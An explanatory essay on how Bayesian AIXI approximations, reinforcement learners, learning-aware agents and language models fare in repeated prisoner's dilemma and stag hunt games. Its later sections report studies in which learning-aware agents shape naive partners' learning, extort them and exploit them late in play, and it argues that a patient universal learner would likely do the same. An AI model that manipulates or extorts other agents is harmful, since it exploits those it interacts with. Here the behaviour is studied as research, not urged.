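The Bayesian agent's success against the two-move version is notable because its prior doesn't contain that opponent. An agent that assumes one round of memory can't represent a player who counts to two. But it can represent one who forgives with probability 1/2 after each cooperative move, which gives the same average wait of two rounds, and this approximation was good enough. For the three-move version, the matching probability is 1/3. (Poland and Hutter give about 0.57, but that corresponds to an average wait of 1.75 rounds.)

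### Why three cooperative moves were too many

Poland and Hutter attribute the failure to the planning depth that exploration requires. The agent explores only if it expects to gain from it. Cooperating three times in a row benefits the agent only if the opponent then responds, and the agent assigns this a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of moves needed. It must therefore plan far enough beyond those moves for the later rewards to make up for the small probability.

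The trade-off is easy to calculate for a simpler agent. Suppose it knows the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and both players have been defecting. It gives probability $w$ to one of the tit-for-tat versions and $1-w$ to constant defection, and it plans eight rounds ahead without discounting. To test for the three-move version, the agent gives up 1 point in each of three rounds and sees the result only in the fourth. The test is worthwhile if $w$ is above 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the two-move version and 0.08 for ordinary tit-for-tat.

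If $w$ is only 0.05, the agent won't test for the three-move version unless it plans at least 37 rounds ahead. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a full plan has about 65,000 branches at eight rounds and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ at 37. Poland and Hutter's agent also becomes more pessimistic with each cooperative move that gets no response.

Discounting also limits how far ahead an agent effectively looks, even with unlimited computing power. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent that plans perfectly over an infinite future tests for the three-move version only if $w$ is above 0.43 at $\gamma = 0.9$, or above about 0.03 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An ideal agent can therefore fail in the same way if it is impatient or if its prior makes such opponents unlikely.

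Results from the *stag hunt* support this explanation. In this game, a player gets 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation even in a single round. Yet the Bayesian agent with a planning depth of eight, which had learned to cooperate with the two-move version in the prisoner's dilemma, did not learn to do so in the stag hunt. At depth nine it did, but it still failed with the three-move version.

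Players do better under mutual defection in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, and each test move loses them 2 points instead of 1. In the simplified calculation, the threshold for testing for the two-move version is 0.43 at depth eight, exactly twice the figure for the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.375 at depth nine.

An agent that always looks the same number of rounds ahead did worse still, and failed with the two-move version even at depth nine. Because its planning window shifts each round, it can abandon a test halfway, so it may never discover that its opponent would reward cooperation.

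### How the expert-advice learner got further

The expert-advice learner sometimes explores at random, whether or not it expects to gain. It also lets each chosen expert play for a block of consecutive rounds, and the blocks grow longer over time.

Suppose the opponent is the three-move version and both players have been defecting. The expert that always cooperates earns nothing for three rounds and 3 points in each round after that. It therefore earns 3 points in a block of four rounds, where constant defection earns 4, and 6 points in a block of five, where constant defection earns 5. With the growth rate that Poland and Hutter used, blocks reach five rounds after about 2,800 rounds and seven after about 17,000. This helps explain why the learner takes so long to succeed.

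Even without a grain of truth, the learner is guaranteed a long-run average loss no worse than that of its best expert against any opponent. But, as in Hutter's theorem for discounted reward, the comparison starts from the position the learner has reached. The bound on the gap also shrinks slowly, in proportion to $T^{-1/10}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

### When the learners met each other

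Two identical Bayesian agents don't randomise, so they make the same move in every round. Each sees only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so it never learns how its partner responds after only one of them cooperates, and its estimates for those two cases stay at 1/2. The agents also can't learn that their moves always match, because Poland and Hutter's restriction on hypotheses excludes the copy environment. Each agent instead treats its partner's moves as responses to the previous round.

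In matching pennies, the same symmetry lets the player who wants the sides to match win every round. For the prisoner's dilemma, Poland and Hutter tried to break the symmetry by giving the second agent a different planning depth, but the two agents then did not learn to cooperate at all.

Matches with the expert-advice learner mostly ended in mutual defection, whether its partner was a Bayesian agent or another expert-advice learner. This is probably because the expert-advice learner plays almost at random early on. The Bayesian agent learns to defect against random play, and the learner's best reply is then to defect too. Occasionally the two learned to cooperate after one or two of the four possible outcomes. In the stag hunt, the same pairings reached mutual cooperation in almost half of the runs.

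### Later approximations of AIXI

Hutter's 2012 overview, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the matrix-game results as confirming AIXI's theoretical optimality as far as limited experiments can. The self-optimising theorem concerns opponents inside the agent's class and ever longer games, so the failure with the three-move version doesn't contradict it, and these runs can do little to confirm it.

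Researchers then moved to other tasks. The best-known later approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned games such as tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter's *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compared several variants of AIXI, including Thompson sampling, in mazes with hidden sources of reward and no second player.

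The closest recent counterpart to the 2005 agent comes from Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*. Their agent also assumes one round of memory and learns the opponent's responses with Laplace's rule. It chooses moves for their expected payoff plus a bonus for information about the opponent. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mahadew and Shock varied the planning horizon and how often the agent updates its estimates, with five runs of 1,000 rounds for each setting. Without noise, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation was:

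| Planning horizon | Against tit-for-tat | Against a second agent of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.00 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| 3 rounds | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| 10 rounds | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The results against tit-for-tat match the earlier calculations: the agent defects with a horizon of one round and mostly cooperates with a longer one.

The top right figure is more surprising, because two agents with a horizon of one round can't be cooperating for the sake of later rewards. The explanation seems to be that they almost always made the same move. At a cooperation rate of 0.92, they averaged 2.85 points per round. The average would be 2.84 if both agents had defected in the other 8% of rounds, and 2.96 if only one had.

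Mahadew and Shock's agent also keeps separate counts for rounds in which it cooperates and rounds in which it defects, although its partner can't see the current move. When the moves always match, the agent learns from these counts to expect its partner to make the same move it does. In effect, it learns that it is in the copy environment, which makes cooperation the better choice even in a single round. Poland and Hutter's agents also made matching moves, but they had no hypothesis under which the match would be a reason to cooperate.

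Random errors reduce cooperation between two of these agents. Mahadew and Shock also ran games in which each intended move flips with some probability, using a version of the agent that knows the error rate and infers its partner's intended move. In longer runs with a horizon of five rounds, two such agents cooperated at a rate of about 0.80 with 5% errors, 0.60 with 10% and 0.25 with 15%. When one agent retaliates after an error, its partner correctly infers that the retaliation was deliberate and retaliates in turn. Cooperation did not suddenly collapse against tit-for-tat, which does not revise its policy in this way.

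The agent needed the information bonus to cooperate often when there was noise. Against tit-for-tat with 10% errors, it reached a cooperation rate of 0.70 with the bonus, but without it the rate never exceeded 0.2 at any substantial error rate. Poland and Hutter's imaginary payoff of 16 similarly encouraged exploration. AIXI has no such bonus and explores only as much as its own plan requires, so both experiments may overstate how much an ideal Bayesian agent would explore.

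### Ordinary reinforcement learners

Most reinforcement learning systems have no explicit beliefs about their opponents. They adjust a neural network after many games so that moves that led to high rewards become more likely. In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden (2022) trained two common kinds, DQN and PPO. DQN learns to estimate the long-run value of each move, while PPO adjusts the probabilities of moves directly. The games lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

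Against tit-for-tat, the agents often learned either to always cooperate or to always defect. The result depended on the discount factor and the *learning rate*, which sets how much the network changes at each update. When two learners trained together, the DQN agents reliably learned to always defect, and the PPO agents defected most of the time.

The learners also failed to cooperate when the games ended at a random round, even though game theory allows cooperation in such games. Backward induction therefore does not seem to fully explain the lack of cooperation in the 100-round games, where the agents could see how many rounds remained.

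The agents cooperated only in small ranges of settings, mostly when they saw fewer past rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, two PPO agents that saw only the last round learned to cooperate at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. At $10^{-5}$, one learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect, and they mostly defected against each other.

Training first against a fixed opponent helped agents cooperate in one case. Barnett and Burden trained PPO agents against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat until a random round and then defects forever. When these agents then trained with each other, they cooperated in about 90% of sampled situations. However, they no longer responded much to what their partner did, so a defector could exploit them. DQN agents that had learned to cooperate with ordinary tit-for-tat switched to constant defection soon after they began training together.

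These results carry over poorly to a universal learner. A Bayesian agent has no learning rate and can revise its beliefs sharply after one move, whereas the DQN pairs trained for about 1,000 games. Unlike AIXI, the networks also treat a changing partner as a fixed part of the environment.

### Learners that influence each other's learning

An agent that expects its partner to learn can try to influence what the partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its policy will change its partner's next update. When the agents could calculate the value of each policy exactly, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in a tit-for-tat manner. Two agents that ignored each other's learning learned to defect.

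*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of cooperation through *extortion*. An extortionate policy makes cooperation the partner's best reply but keeps more than half of the gains. For example, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.8 if its partner cooperated in the last round and always defects if its partner defected. A partner that always cooperates averages 1.6 points per round, while the extorter averages 2.2. A partner that always defects averages only 1, so it does better by cooperating.

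Meulemans and colleagues used the same payoffs minus 1 point each, which doesn't change any best reply. They trained *learning-aware* agents, which see several games in a row, so they can observe how a partner changes between games. Their partners were *naive learners*, which see only the current game and update after it. The learning-aware agents rarely defected at first, which taught the naive learners to cooperate, and then exploited them towards the end.

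Extorting another extorter doesn't work. When two learning-aware agents that had learned to extort were trained against each other, both became more cooperative. In a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware ones extorted the naive ones and cooperated with each other. Groups without naive learners fell into mutual defection. A mixed group also fell into mutual defection when it used the same kind of network but a different training rule, which gave the wrong relative weight to rewards in the current game and in later ones.

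A patient universal learner would not need a special method to influence a naive partner. Its prior includes naive learners, and once it recognises one, it can account for the partner's updates by planning over a long horizon. These experiments therefore give some reason to expect such an agent to exploit weaker learners. The result for two learning-aware agents is harder to apply to universal learners, because it depended on which partners the agents met in training.

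### Sequence models trained against varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), several of whom also developed the theory of embedded agents, removed the separation between naive and learning-aware agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained networks that adapt to an opponent within a single 100-round game while their weights stay fixed. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a simple player that remembered only the last round. The simple player's five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each outcome of the last round, were drawn uniformly at random. The network had to work out from play which kind of opponent it faced.

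The simulations used two training methods, A2C and *predictive policy improvement*. A2C is a standard method that adjusts move probabilities directly. Predictive policy improvement approximates the embedded Bayesian agent of Meulemans and colleagues. Its network predicts the agent's own moves, the opponent's moves and the rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then somewhat raises the probability of moves with higher simulated rewards. The network then trains again on the resulting games.

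With both methods, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other across ten runs. Two controls ended in mutual defection:

- **Known opponents.** The network received the simple player's probabilities at the start of the game, or a signal that its opponent was another learner.
- **No simple players.** The network trained only against another learning network.

Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on agents having to identify their opponent during play. To test this, they trained a network against simple players only, froze it, and trained a second network against it. The second network learned to extort the first. With the payoffs used here, the second network averaged about 1.9 points per round under predictive policy improvement and 2.25 under A2C. When two extorting networks trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, although some A2C pairs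 later fell back into mutual defection.

The frozen network closely resembles Poland and Hutter's Bayesian agent. Both learned to play against opponents with one round of memory and uniformly distributed response probabilities, and a perfect predictor of those opponents would use Laplace's rule. A Bayesian agent with this prior can therefore probably be extorted too. Giving in is the better choice for an agent that takes its partner's policy as fixed, since in the example above it earns 1.6 points instead of 1. An agent that knew its partner was still learning might do better by refusing, because refusal could teach the partner to demand less.

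The experiment is weaker evidence for the embedded agents' distinctive reason to cooperate, which is that a similar partner will probably make the same choice. A2C networks also cooperated, although they don't predict their own moves. Networks that received a signal that their opponent was another learner defected, although the signal should, if anything, have made this reasoning easier. However, separately trained networks are not exact copies, so the experiment doesn't test the twin prisoner's dilemma.

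Predictive policy improvement also differs from ideal planning, which always takes the best move. A simulated advantage of 10 points multiplies the odds of a move by only about 1.1. A move that the network predicts with probability zero stays at zero, however good it would be. Weis and colleagues prove that if training settles with perfect predictions, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. Their proof lets the agent believe that any move it never makes would bring the lowest possible reward from then on, so permanent defection and permanent cooperation can both satisfy the theorem.

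### Language models

Large language models are also sequence predictors, and they often cooperate in short games. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports five-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. GPT-5.5 cooperated in 95.4% of moves and GLM-4.7 in 77.9%. With persistent defectors in the group, the rates fell to 83.0% and 65.4%. These lower rates include the defectors' own moves, which may account for part of the fall.

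A language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about cooperation, and trained further on how to behave. Its moves in such a game may therefore reflect what it has learned about how people play or ought to play, rather than a calculation of its own expected payoff. Testing the model in a single-round game against an opponent it knows is moving at random would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that maximises its own payoff defects there whatever it believes about reciprocity.
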